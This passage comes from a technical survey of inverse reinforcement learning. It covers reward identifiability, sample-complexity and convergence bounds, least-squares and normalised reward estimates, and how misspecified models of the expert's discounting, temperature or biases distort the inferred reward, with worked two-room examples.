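ρ = max (H − h + 1) × (Σ |P̂_h(s'|s,a) − P_h(s'|s,a)| + mistake),

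where the maximum is over steps, states and actions. The mistake term is 1 if the estimate is wrong about whether the expert ever takes that action, and 0 otherwise. The new reward may exceed the bound of 1 by up to ρ, so divide it by 1 + ρ, which doesn't affect which actions are optimal. The total change is then at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The same argument works in the other direction, so this bounds the Hausdorff distance, and the estimated set converges to the true one as ρ goes to zero.

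This argument can fail if the reward must be state-only. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions that each lead to room X or room Y. The expert's action leads to X with probability 0.501 and the other action with probability 0.5, so the compatible state-only rewards have r(X) ≥ r(Y). If the observer estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, the inequality reverses. The reward of 1 in X and −1 in Y is then 1 away from the nearest reward compatible with the estimate, and Metelli and colleagues show that this gap does not shrink however small the error in the probabilities. If the reward may depend on the action, a bonus of 0.002 for the expert's action is enough to offset the error.

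With enough data, the observer will estimate a probability above 0.5 and get the inequality right. But if both actions lead to X with probability exactly 0.5, every state-only reward is compatible, while the estimated probabilities almost always differ slightly and rule out half of them. The estimated set stays at a distance of 1 from the true set however much data the observer collects, so replacing the true probabilities with the observed frequencies is not a consistent way to estimate the state-only set. Treating two probabilities as equal whenever their estimates differ by less than a threshold could restore consistency, provided the threshold shrinks slowly enough as the data grow. Metelli and colleagues found that a tiny error in the probabilities can also change the set abruptly when the reward must be the same at every step or must give the expert's actions a minimum margin.

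### How many samples the set requires

For the unrestricted set, Metelli and colleagues assume that the observer can pick any state, action and step and see a sampled next state and the expert's choice. This is much more convenient than a fixed set of recordings, where coverage also matters. Their algorithm samples every combination equally often. To get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of samples of order

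(H³|S||A|/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + |S|),

up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ because the observer can pool samples from different steps.

They also proved a minimax lower bound of the same order. Any algorithm that meets this requirement needs at least that many samples on average, up to a constant, on some problem. One part of the proof uses environments in which each action the expert avoids makes half of the possible next states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The extra factor of |S| arises because the number of such patterns grows exponentially with |S|, and the learner has to work out which one it faces.

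The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. For 9 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, an error of 0.1 and 97% confidence, the lower bound is about 10,800 samples, while the algorithm's guarantee requires about 2.9 billion. Both figures are for an observer who already knows the expert's policy.

The 2021 paper had a weaker requirement and a smaller bound. Metelli and colleagues fixed one reward in the true set and one in the estimated set, and required only that each have a close counterpart in the other set. They measured closeness by the optimal Q values in the environment where the reward will be used, which has discount factor γ'. For rewards of size at most R_max, uniform sampling then needs on the order of

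γ²R_max²|S||A| / ((1 − γ')²(1 − γ)²ε²)

samples, up to logarithms. The extra factor of |S| is missing because a fixed reward has a fixed value function V, and the observer only has to estimate the average of V over next states. To cover the whole set, the observer has to estimate that average for every possible V at once, which amounts to estimating the full distribution of next states. Metelli and colleagues could not say whether the 2021 bound was the best possible.

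In large environments, even one factor of |S| is too large. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) bounds the Hausdorff distance in problems where d features describe each state and action, with confidence intervals that depend on d.

In all these results, the estimated set converges to the true set, which contains the true reward. Some estimated reward is therefore close to the true one, but the data don't determine which, so anyone who needs a single reward still has to choose. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a reward from the estimated set, on 200 randomly generated MDPs, and scored the resulting policies on the true reward. Policies from randomly chosen rewards improved as the data grew, but more slowly than those from the three methods with a definite criterion, such as choosing the largest margin.

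### The least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues make the choice part of the definition of the target. For a soft-optimal expert, they choose the compatible reward that minimises

Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)²,

where ρ(s,a) is now the long-run share of steps on which the expert is in state s and takes action a. They call it the canonical least-squares reward.

The least-squares reward can be computed by weighted regression. One compatible reward is λ log π(a|s), and all the others differ from it by potential shaping. The possible shaping terms Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a] form a linear space, so we can regress λ log π on them with weights ρ and keep the residual. The residual is unique because the weighted length of a shaping term is at least 1 − γ times that of Φ, and therefore two different potentials cannot give the same term. Constants are among the shaping terms, so the residual always averages zero,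 and so does every expert's reward under its own least-squares reward.

In the two rooms at λ = 1, every compatible reward consists of a constant c, a bonus x for heading for B and a bonus d for beginning the step in B, with x + 0.5d = 0.5. The expert heads for B with probability 0.622 from either room, so it is also in B on 62.2% of its steps, and its choice is independent of where it is. Both bonuses therefore have the same variance per unit, 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235. The average of r² is the squared mean plus the variance, or

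(c + 0.622(x + d))² + 0.235(x² + d²).

The second term is smallest at x = 0.4 and d = 0.2, and c = −0.373 makes the first term zero. The second row of this table shows the resulting reward, and the third row shows the same calculation for a more patient expert with the same true reward.

| Reward | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Least-squares reward, γ = 0.5 | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
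| Least-squares reward, γ = 0.9 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.22 |

The least-squares reward differs from the true one by more than a constant. Under the true reward, leaving B earns 1 more than leaving A, but under the least-squares reward it earns 0.2 less. The rule selects small rewards, and an immediate bonus for going to B produces the expert's preference for B with less variation in reward than a later reward would. In the least-squares reward, the preference therefore comes mostly from that bonus. The demonstrations do not support this explanation over the true one.

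The two lower rows also differ from each other by more than a constant, although both experts want the same thing. An observer who compared people by their least-squares rewards could therefore mistake a difference in patience for a difference in preferences.

### How fast the least-squares estimate converges

Belomestny and colleagues estimate this reward in two steps. They first fit a policy π̂ to one long recording of N steps by maximum likelihood, with an optional penalty for complexity. They then replace λ log π with λ log π̂ and subtract its projection. A projection never makes a vector longer, so the second step doesn't magnify the error from the first if we measure both errors with the weights ρ.

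The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The observer knows γ and λ.
- The expert's state and action mix geometrically, with mixing time τ.
- Every policy in the candidate class gives each action a probability of at least α > 0.
- The class is not too large. In effect, it has a finite number of parameters D.

If the class contains the expert's policy and there is no penalty, the squared error Σ ρ(s,a)(R̂(s,a) − R_LS(s,a))², where R_LS is the least-squares reward, is at most of order λ²Dτ/N with high probability, up to logarithmic factors that include log(1/α). Ignoring those factors, four times as much data halves the bound on the square root of this error. If the class doesn't contain the expert's policy, the bound has an additional term for the distance to the best policy in the class, and more data don't reduce that term.

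With continuous states, the policy class has to grow with the data. Suppose that m numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state and that the expert's Q function has smoothness k, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. With neural networks as the policy class, the squared error is then of order

(λ²|A|τ/N)^(2k/(2k + m)),

again up to logarithms. With k = 2 and four state variables, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and with ten variables it takes 128 times as much.

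Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so the rates match up to logarithms and the mixing time. But the lower bound is for estimating λ log π plus a shaping term fixed in advance, while the shaping term in the least-squares reward depends on the policy. The projection discards part of λ log π and might discard some of the error with it, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out a faster rate for the least-squares reward.

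The upper bounds so far also assume an exact projection, which requires the true transition probabilities and the true weights ρ. In the two rooms, the observer can estimate both by counting. For continuous states, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with p basis functions and solve for the reward step by step along a second, independent recording. Their error bound has four parts, which come from the estimated policy, the basis functions, the use of the estimated policy within the projection, and the step-by-step solution. When the transition densities have smoothness k, the part from the basis functions shrinks at the rate p^(−k/m). It shrinks only as p grows, so for a fixed p the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to the least-squares reward. Some of the other parts have constants that depend on p and may grow with it.

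### A rate of 1/n, and the norm that goes with it

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, and a soft-optimal model for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The data are n independent recorded demonstrations. They estimate θ\*, which minimises the expected min-max IRL loss and equals the true parameter if the model is correct and the parameter is identified. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank only as 1/√n and grew with the square of the number of steps.

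They measure the error in the weights by Δ·KΔ, where Δ = θ̂ − θ\* and K is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for large enough n, this squared error is at most a constant times

d_eff log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(κn²).

Here B bounds the total features of a recording, and κ is a positive lower bound on the curvature in every direction. The effective dimension d_eff is the trace of ΣK⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the total features in the expert's recordings. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, d_eff equals λ times the number of weights.

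The proof uses the fact that the loss on the recordings differs from the expected loss only by a term linear in θ. The size of that term depends on the gap between the average features in the recordings and their expected value, and this gap shrinks like 1/√n. Adding a linear term to a curved function moves its minimum at most in proportion to the term's size, so Δ also shrinks like 1/√n, and its square like 1/n. The hard part is showing that the curvature doesn't change too quickly near θ\*.

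A lower bound of order λ/n times the number of weights shows that no estimator can do better by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct. Random transitions add noise to the recorded features, which may make d_eff larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could avoid this increase, but maximizing the likelihood is a nonconvex problem, and they leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

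The matrix K affects what the rate means for the reward. In a simple example with the two rooms, each recording starts in A and lasts two steps, without discounting. Each step that begins in B earns d, whose true value is 1, and each step that begins in A earns 0. The log-odds of switching on the first step are then d/λ, and K is the single number p(1 − p)/λ, where p is the probability of switching.

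| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.197 | 0.00000004 |
| Typical squared error measured with K | 1/n | 0.05/n |
| Typical squared error in d itself | 5.1/n | 1,200,000/n |
| Recordings for a standard error of 0.01 in d | 51,000 | 12 billion |

The less random expert is 20 times easier to learn from when error is measured with K, but more than 200,000 times harder when it is measured in units of reward. The rate is 1/n in both columns, but at λ = 0.05 almost any large value of d leads to the same recordings, so K gives errors in d very little weight. How large n must be for the theorem's bound to apply also depends on the curvature. At λ = 0.05, the bound requires on the order of a billion recordings.

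The theorem also bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the expert's recordings and the distribution the inferred reward would produce. If the model is correct, this divergence goes to zero at the rate 1/n too. The divergence compares behaviour, so the result is meaningful even when the reward is not identified. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say their analysis extends to that case if rewards that produce the same behaviour are treated as one.

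### Quantities that all compatible rewards share

An observer can sometimes compare policies without knowing the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) proves that for a soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, using log π(a|s) as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. This works because log π(a|s) differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount from a given starting state.

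In the two rooms, for example, always heading for B from A is worth 1 more than always staying in A under every compatible reward. With log π as the reward, the difference is 2 log 0.622 − 2 log 0.378 = 1. The rewards agree on this difference only if we use the expert's transitions and discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the difference would be 9 under the true reward and 5 under log π.

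An observer could estimate such a quantity by fitting the policy with a flexible machine-learning method and putting the result into the formula. But flexible methods usually smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore add a correction based on the efficient influence function, which describes how the quantity responds to small changes in the data distribution.

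Suppose that smoothing leads an observer to estimate the probability of heading for B as 0.60 instead of 0.622, in both rooms. If p is that probability, the difference between the two plans is 2 log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.811 at p = 0.60. The slope there is 2/(0.60 × 0.40) = 8.33. In a very large sample, the expert heads for B in 62.2% of its choices, 2.25 percentage points more than the fitted policy predicts, so the correction is 8.33 × 0.0225 = 0.187. The corrected estimate is 0.998, close to the true difference of 1.

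The correction removes the part of the error that is proportional to the error in the fitted policy, leaving a part roughly proportional to the square of the policy error. In the general method, a second correction does the same for errors in the transitions. If the errors in all the fitted parts shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of recordings, the remaining error is negligible next to 1/√n. The estimate is then asymptotically normal, which allows valid confidence intervals. It also has the smallest variance of any regular estimator without further assumptions about the policy or transitions, which van der Laan and colleagues call semiparametric efficiency. They assume, among other things, that every action's probability has a positive lower bound.

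### Efficient estimates of a normalised reward

For questions about the reward itself, van der Laan and colleagues add a normalisation. The observer chooses a policy ν and a function g of the state, and assumes that

Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) in every state, with the sum over actions.

An anchor action is the special case in which ν always takes that action. To recover the reward, let q be the Q function of an agent that follows ν and earns log π(a|s) − g(s) at each step. The normalised reward is then

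r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σ ν(a'|s) q(s,a'), with the sum over actions a'.

The same kind of correction gives efficient estimates of averages and other smooth functions of this reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) also uses this normalisation and describes ν as only selecting one reward from an equivalence class.

If ν chooses by coin toss and g is zero, the estimates in the two rooms converge to 0.25 for heading for B and −0.25 for the other action, the reward we calculated earlier under that assumption. A 95% confidence interval for the reward of leaving B would narrow to −0.25, although the true reward is 1. Even the expert's average reward per step depends on the normalisation. It is 0.62 under the true reward, 0.06 under this one and zero under the least-squares reward.

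Instead of guessing the normalisation g, one can take it from separate data that records the actual rewards of actions drawn from ν, as van der Laan and colleagues point out. Suppose an experimenter lets an agent choose its actions by coin toss in the two rooms and measures an average reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, in units that make λ equal to 1. With these values for g, the formula returns the true reward for all four actions, so the estimates now converge to it.

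## What does unlimited data converge to when the model of the expert is wrong?

Every method so far recovers the true reward only if the behavioural model is right, including its discount factor and temperature. No simple model describes people exactly. With a wrong model, maximum likelihood usually still converges as demonstrations accumulate, but to the reward under which the model best fits the expert's behaviour, which may not be the expert's reward.

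### The closest wrong model

Under the earlier technical conditions, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value whether or not the model is correct. Let π be the expert's real policy, π_θ the policy that the model predicts for reward parameters θ, and d(s) the share of recorded choices that the expert makes in state s. The value of θ that maximises the expected log-likelihood is the one that minimises

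Σ d(s) Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_θ(a|s)),

where the first sum is over states and the second over actions. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and the predicted choices, as in the consistency proof. If the model is wrong, the minimum may be above zero, or a false parameter may attain zero.

The limit can depend on which states the data come from, because of the weights d(s). Suppose the expert in the two-room example has the true reward and chooses soft-optimally in A, but out of habit stays in B with probability 0.9. The observer assumes a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward. That model predicts the same probability of choosing B in both rooms, so its best fit matches the average frequency of choosing B in the data. In one long recording, the expert makes 86% of its choices in B, the average is 0.862, and the inferred difference in reward between the rooms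 converges to 3.66, although the true difference is 1. If the observer collects equally many choices from each room, the average is 0.761 and the inferred difference converges to 2.32. A correct model would give the same limit for both datasets.

This error is detectable because the expert behaves differently in the two rooms, while the model predicts the same behavior in both. A model with the wrong discount factor or temperature can still match the expert's behavior, so the demonstrations may not expose the error.

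### An unknown discount factor or temperature

With a state-only reward, the log-odds of heading for B in the two rooms are γ(r(B) − r(A))/λ. The demonstrations determine this number, which is 0.5, and nothing else about the three quantities in it. The inferred difference is therefore 0.5λ/γ, with whatever values of λ and γ the observer assumes:

| Assumed γ | Assumed λ | Inferred r(B) − r(A) |
|---|---|---|
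| 0.5 (true) | 1 (true) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |

All four rows predict the expert's behaviour perfectly, so no test of fit on these demonstrations can distinguish them, as with a false anchor. In the last row, two errors happen to cancel.

Assuming the wrong temperature λ changes only the scale of the recovered reward, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on the ratio r/λ. The error still matters when comparing people. If two people value B equally but one chooses more randomly, an observer who assumes the same λ for both will conclude that the more random one values B less.

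A wrong discount factor can do more damage, even when the reward is state-only. Suppose a traveller at a fork can reach an inn worth 1 in one step or an inn worth 1.5 in two steps, with no other rewards. At λ = 1, the log-odds of choosing the far inn are 1.5γ² − γ, which is −0.125 when γ = 0.5. An observer who knows the value of the near inn but assumes γ = 0.9 solves 0.81y − 0.9 = −0.125 for the far inn's value y and gets y ≈ 0.96. The observer mistakes the traveller's impatience for a lower reward and concludes that the far inn is worth less than the near one.

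Discount factors are hard to estimate in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. An experimenter who can add rewards of known size could measure both γ and λ. In the two rooms, an extra reward of 1 for each move that leads to B raises the log-odds by 1/λ, and an extra reward of 1 for each step that begins in B raises them by γ/λ. Dividing the second effect by the first gives γ.

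### Which errors each model tolerates

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors are harmless for each of the three standard models. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward that reproduces the expert's policy under the assumed model. They then ask whether this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

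| Observer's model | Same optimal policies if the expert really... | Same ranking of all policies if the expert really... |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational at some temperature |
| Soft-optimal | (no simple description) | is soft-optimal at some temperature |
| Optimal | takes exactly the best actions | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |

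The Boltzmann-rational model performs best. Suppose an expert chooses the better room nine times out of ten, however much better it is. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will infer a difference of 4.39 between the rooms, even if the true difference is 0.01, but will still correctly identify the better room.

The guarantee does not extend to soft-optimal experts, because their most frequent action may not be the best one. Suppose again that room B has no exit, but that it now earns only 0.4 per step, while A earns 0. An optimal expert would move to B. A soft-optimal expert at λ = 1 leaves A with probability only 0.45, because moving to B would give up entropy. An observer who mistakes this expert for a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1, another standard softmax model, will infer a reward of −0.20 in B, which has the wrong sign.

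None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model under which potential shaping, or redistribution of reward over next states, leaves behaviour unchanged. But the criterion treats a slightly wrong ranking the same as a completely wrong one. They suspect that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct optimal policies, but leave the question to later work.

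### A distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate use a STARC metric to tell small errors from large ones. The metric replaces each reward with the one that has the smallest sum of squared entries among all rewards that differ from the original by potential shaping or redistribution. It then rescales each replacement to length 1, unless the replacement is zero. The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their rescaled replacements.

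Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The metric ignores scale, so the rewards in all four rows of the discount factor and temperature table are at distance 0 from one another. A small distance guarantees, up to a constant factor, that someone who optimises one reward will not lose much on the other. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at distance 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between such rewards is 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are at distance 0.71.

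Their first result with this metric is that if the behavioural model is continuous, as the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models are, two policies can be arbitrarily close while their rewards are at distance 1 or more. In the two-room example, suppose B is worth 0.01 more than A in one case and 0.01 less in the other. The expert heads for B with probability 0.501 in the first case and 0.499 in the second, so the policies are almost identical, but the rewards are at distance 1.

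Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate show that shaping can make a reward large without changing the preference: with 10 in A and 10.01 in B, the reward is large but the expert is still almost indifferent. It does help to limit the strength of the preference itself, after removing the shaping. If we know that the rooms differ by at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, the probability of heading for B is at least 0.562 or at most 0.438, and an error of less than 0.06 can't reverse the answer. In general, if the strength has both a lower and an upper limit, a sufficiently small change in policy guarantees a small distance. I therefore read this theorem as a warning about experts who barely care, or who care so much that they hardly ever err. It does not contradict the consistency theorem, in which the true reward stays fixed while the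 estimation error shrinks, because here we fix the error and look for the worst reward.

If the assumed discount factor γ is wrong, the guaranteed distance is never below 0.5, however close γ is to the true value, unless actions have no effect on where the agent goes. In the two-room example, suppose heading for B adds 50.5 to the reward from either room, and every step that begins in B subtracts 100. With γ = 0.5 the log-odds of heading for B are 50.5 − 50 = 0.5, so this expert behaves just like the original one. An observer who assumes γ = 0.51 infers some reward that favours B at that discount factor. But at γ = 0.51 the expert's true reward favours A, because 50.5 − 51 = −0.5. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore makes the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

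The example needs an immediate gain and a later loss that almost cancel, and each must be about a hundred times larger than the preference that remains. For the original reward, the same error in γ changes only the scale. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every reward, but it doesn't establish how often the counterexamples occur. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could remove the counterexamples, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. Restricting them to state-only rewards is enough in the two-room example, but not at the fork in the road.

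Their theorem for wrong transition probabilities has the same form and relies on rewards that depend on the next state. For example, suppose an agent on slippery ground steps right and moves right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. An observer who believes the ground is firm would expect only straight steps and conclude that opposite directions are optimal under the two rewards.

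### When small model errors cause small reward errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the reward error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true parameters θ\*, and the model error by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the expert's real choices and those the model predicts for the true reward. Under their main assumption, the expected squared error is at most

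(2/c) D.

Hong and colleagues assume that, for both the real expert and the model, the log-probabilities of actions curve downwards in θ at a rate of at least c > 0 everywhere, which they call strong log-concavity. With unlimited data the proof is short. The inferred θ̃ maximises the expected log-likelihood, so the curvature makes the log-likelihood at least (c/2)(θ̃ − θ\*)² lower at θ\* than at θ̃. The difference can't exceed D, because D is the gap between the log-likelihood at θ\* and that of a perfect fit. This proof uses the curvature assumption only for the model.

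We can check the bound for the case of the observer who assumed λ = 2. The model predicts that an expert with the true reward heads for B with probability 0.562, but the real probability is 0.622, so D is about 0.0075. If the observer considers differences between 0 and 3, c is about 0.0136 and the bound is 1.10. The actual squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1.

The constant c goes to zero as the expert approaches optimality, so the inferred reward is most sensitive to small flaws in the model when the expert is nearly optimal. Suppose the two-room expert picks an action at random on 1% of its choices, and the observer doesn't allow for these slips. At λ = 1 the inferred difference converges to 0.99, which is almost right. At λ = 0.05 the slips change the expert's behaviour by only half a percentage point, but they account for nearly all of its moves toward A, and the inferred difference converges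 to 0.53, just over half the true value.

If shaping is possible, c is zero and the bound is uninformative. Hong and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the reward is identifiable, which Skalse and Abate criticise because it rarely holds. They also object to measuring the distance between parameters. A reward that is 0.01 higher in one room and a reward that is 0.01 higher in the other are very close by that measure but maximally distant by the STARC metric. Parameter distance seems more sensible for predicting how the expert behaves in the two rooms, and the STARC metric for deciding which room to build more of.

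Hong and colleagues also prove that when actions are continuous, an expert who differs arbitrarily little from the model can still produce data that lead to a very wrong reward. But the proof uses an expert biased toward exactly the actions in the dataset, within intervals that narrow as the dataset grows. No fixed expert behaves this way, so the theorem doesn't describe what happens when an observer keeps recording the same person.

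In experiments by Hong and colleagues, reward error rose steadily with model error. In small grids, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, the researchers trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model moved from a near-optimal player toward this imitation, the reward error fell. Each experiment had a single unknown, such as the value of the goal or the location of the pad, which limited how an error in the model could distort the inferred reward. One of the simulated players was still learning the game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even work on imperfect people has generally assumed a policy that stays fixed over time.

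### Irrational behaviour can be informative

An expert who deviates from optimal behaviour isn't necessarily harder to learn from if the observer knows how the expert deviates. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased people by changing parts of the Bellman equation: the maximum, the transition probabilities, the reward or the discounting. It computed exactly what an observer with the right model of the bias would believe after watching them. In random environments with 64 candidate rewards, every bias except one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

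A bias, such as a short planning horizon, can make behaviour depend more on the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate rewards. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless the reward strongly favoured speed, when they tried to overtake by leaving the road. An observer who knew the planning horizon gave the true reward a probability of about 0.50 (as a geometric mean) after watching the three-step driver, but only 0.25, no better than guessing among the four, after watching the seven-step driver.

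The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often ended up with worse beliefs than before it saw any data. In many cases, though, the observer only needed to know the type of bias, not its strength. An observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

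The observer can also be wrong about which options the expert considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that the shopper likes paying more. Some of these errors are harmless on average. In the worst case, the person chooses the option that the true reward ranks lowest among those the observer has in mind, and the observer infers the opposite of that reward. A person in room A who doesn't know about the door will stay there forever, and each further recording will strengthen the observer's belief that A is the better room.

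### When the planning rule is unknown too

Every assumed model of the expert is wrong to some degree. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the model cannot be inferred from the demonstrations along with the reward without further assumptions. They call a rule that turns rewards into policies a planner. Any reward can be paired with a planner that turns it into the observed policy.

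For an optimal expert in the two rooms, who switches in A and stays in B, these pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the total reward | 0 in A, 1 in B |
| Minimises the total reward | 0 in A, −1 in B |
| Maximises the immediate reward only | 1 for switching in A and for staying in B, otherwise 0 |
| Switches in A and stays in B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

More data can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the exact policy. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy a learner adopts, there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

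Preferring the simplest pair that fits does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for any pair that fits, including the true one, needs only a few more instructions to produce the bottom row of the table. The added instructions run the planner on the reward, record the resulting policy, and output a planner that always follows it. The same method produces the row above. Both degenerate pairs therefore have programs nearly as short as the shortest one for any pair that fits. The first and second rows are also almost equally simple, because the program only has to change two signs to get from one to the other.

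This is also why observing the expert in more environments doesn't solve the problem. The degenerate planner can contain the true planner and reward as a subroutine, so it doesn't need a long list of policies. Requiring one reward for all environments would exclude the planner that uses only immediate rewards, since its reward has to change whenever the policy does, but it wouldn't exclude the minimiser or the planner that ignores its reward.

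The argument has two weaknesses. First, "nearly as short" means within a constant that depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann must assume a reasonable language but cannot define one. The constant matters because a prior that halves with each extra bit gives a pair that is ten bits shorter about a thousand times the weight. Nothing connects that advantage to the truth, and a different language could give it to the minimiser. Second, they only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, citing how detailed human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. Without this conjecture, simplicity might rank the true pair near the top. But it would not separate the true pair from its mirror image, and the method would still be unsafe because acting on the mirror image would mean taking the worst possible actions.

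### Assumptions and evidence that could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Even a weak normative assumption, such as that people do better than chance at getting what they want, excludes the minimiser.

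Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They represented the planner as a neural network and assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because the minimiser also plans in the same way across tasks. They therefore added either the assumption that the person is close to optimal or a set of tasks in which the observer knows the reward. In the second case, the network learns the planner from those tasks, and the observer then searches for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in the rest.

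Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a much less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. This is a limitation of the 2019 networks, not of the idea. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a variant that trains on examples of behaviour with known rewards and learns to infer reward from behaviour without a separate planner.

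Both approaches need tasks in which someone knows what the person wants. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they saw no way to establish this for real ones. People's answers about what they want may also be biased, and inferring it from their other behaviour requires another model. Offering people money to go to room A and watching whether they go would distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser only if we assume they want the money.

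## Does an unidentified reward still predict behaviour in a new environment?

Skalse and colleagues point out that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because all the rewards compatible with the demonstrations may lead to the same decisions. This argument works well for planning in the environment where the expert was recorded, but it often fails when the environment changes, which is when an inferred reward should be more useful than a copied policy.

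### What each use can tolerate

Skalse and colleagues turn the reply into a test. Treat the data source as a function f, so that unlimited data reveal f(r) when the true reward is r. Treat the use as another function g, such as the best plan in a given environment. The data are sufficient for the use if

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂), for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

The data are enough to answer a question only if all rewards compatible with them give the same answer. The table below shows the results of this test for two kinds of expert, assuming that the optimal expert's policy reveals every best action. "Not enough" means that some compatible rewards give different answers.

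| Use | Soft-optimal expert | Optimal expert |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best plan in the same environment | Enough | Enough |
| Rank all plans from a given start in the same environment | Enough | Not enough |
| Predict a soft-optimal person's response to a known extra payment | Enough | Not enough |
| Decide which state the expert would rather start in | Not enough | Not enough |
| Find the best plan under a new discount factor | Not enough | Not enough |
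| Find the best plan under new transitions | Not enough | Not enough |

Potential shaping adds the same total to every plan that begins in a given state, which explains the left-hand column. Adding a known payment to a shaped reward gives the same result as adding the payment first and then shaping, so predictions about payments also hold. But shaping adds different totals to plans that begin in different states. In the two-room example, an observer who wants to put the expert in the room it prefers would choose B under the true reward and A under the rival reward, which gives 1 for moving to B and −1 for moving back.

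Skalse and Abate conclude that the reward ambiguity left by a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert causes no problems if the behavioural model is correct and the environment stays the same. An optimal expert's demonstrations don't reveal how the reward ranks suboptimal plans, which matters if the learner can't carry out the best plan and has to choose another.

### The rival reward under a new discount factor

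To see what happens when the environment changes, suppose that the observer infers the true reward shaped by a potential Φ. The observer then uses it with a new discount factor γ' and new transitions, and E' is the average over those transitions. In the new environment, the inferred reward equals the true one, plus a shaping term that has no effect there, plus

γ'E'[Φ(s')|s,a] − γE[Φ(s')|s,a].

This last term is zero if nothing has changed. Otherwise it acts like a real bonus or penalty for taking action a.

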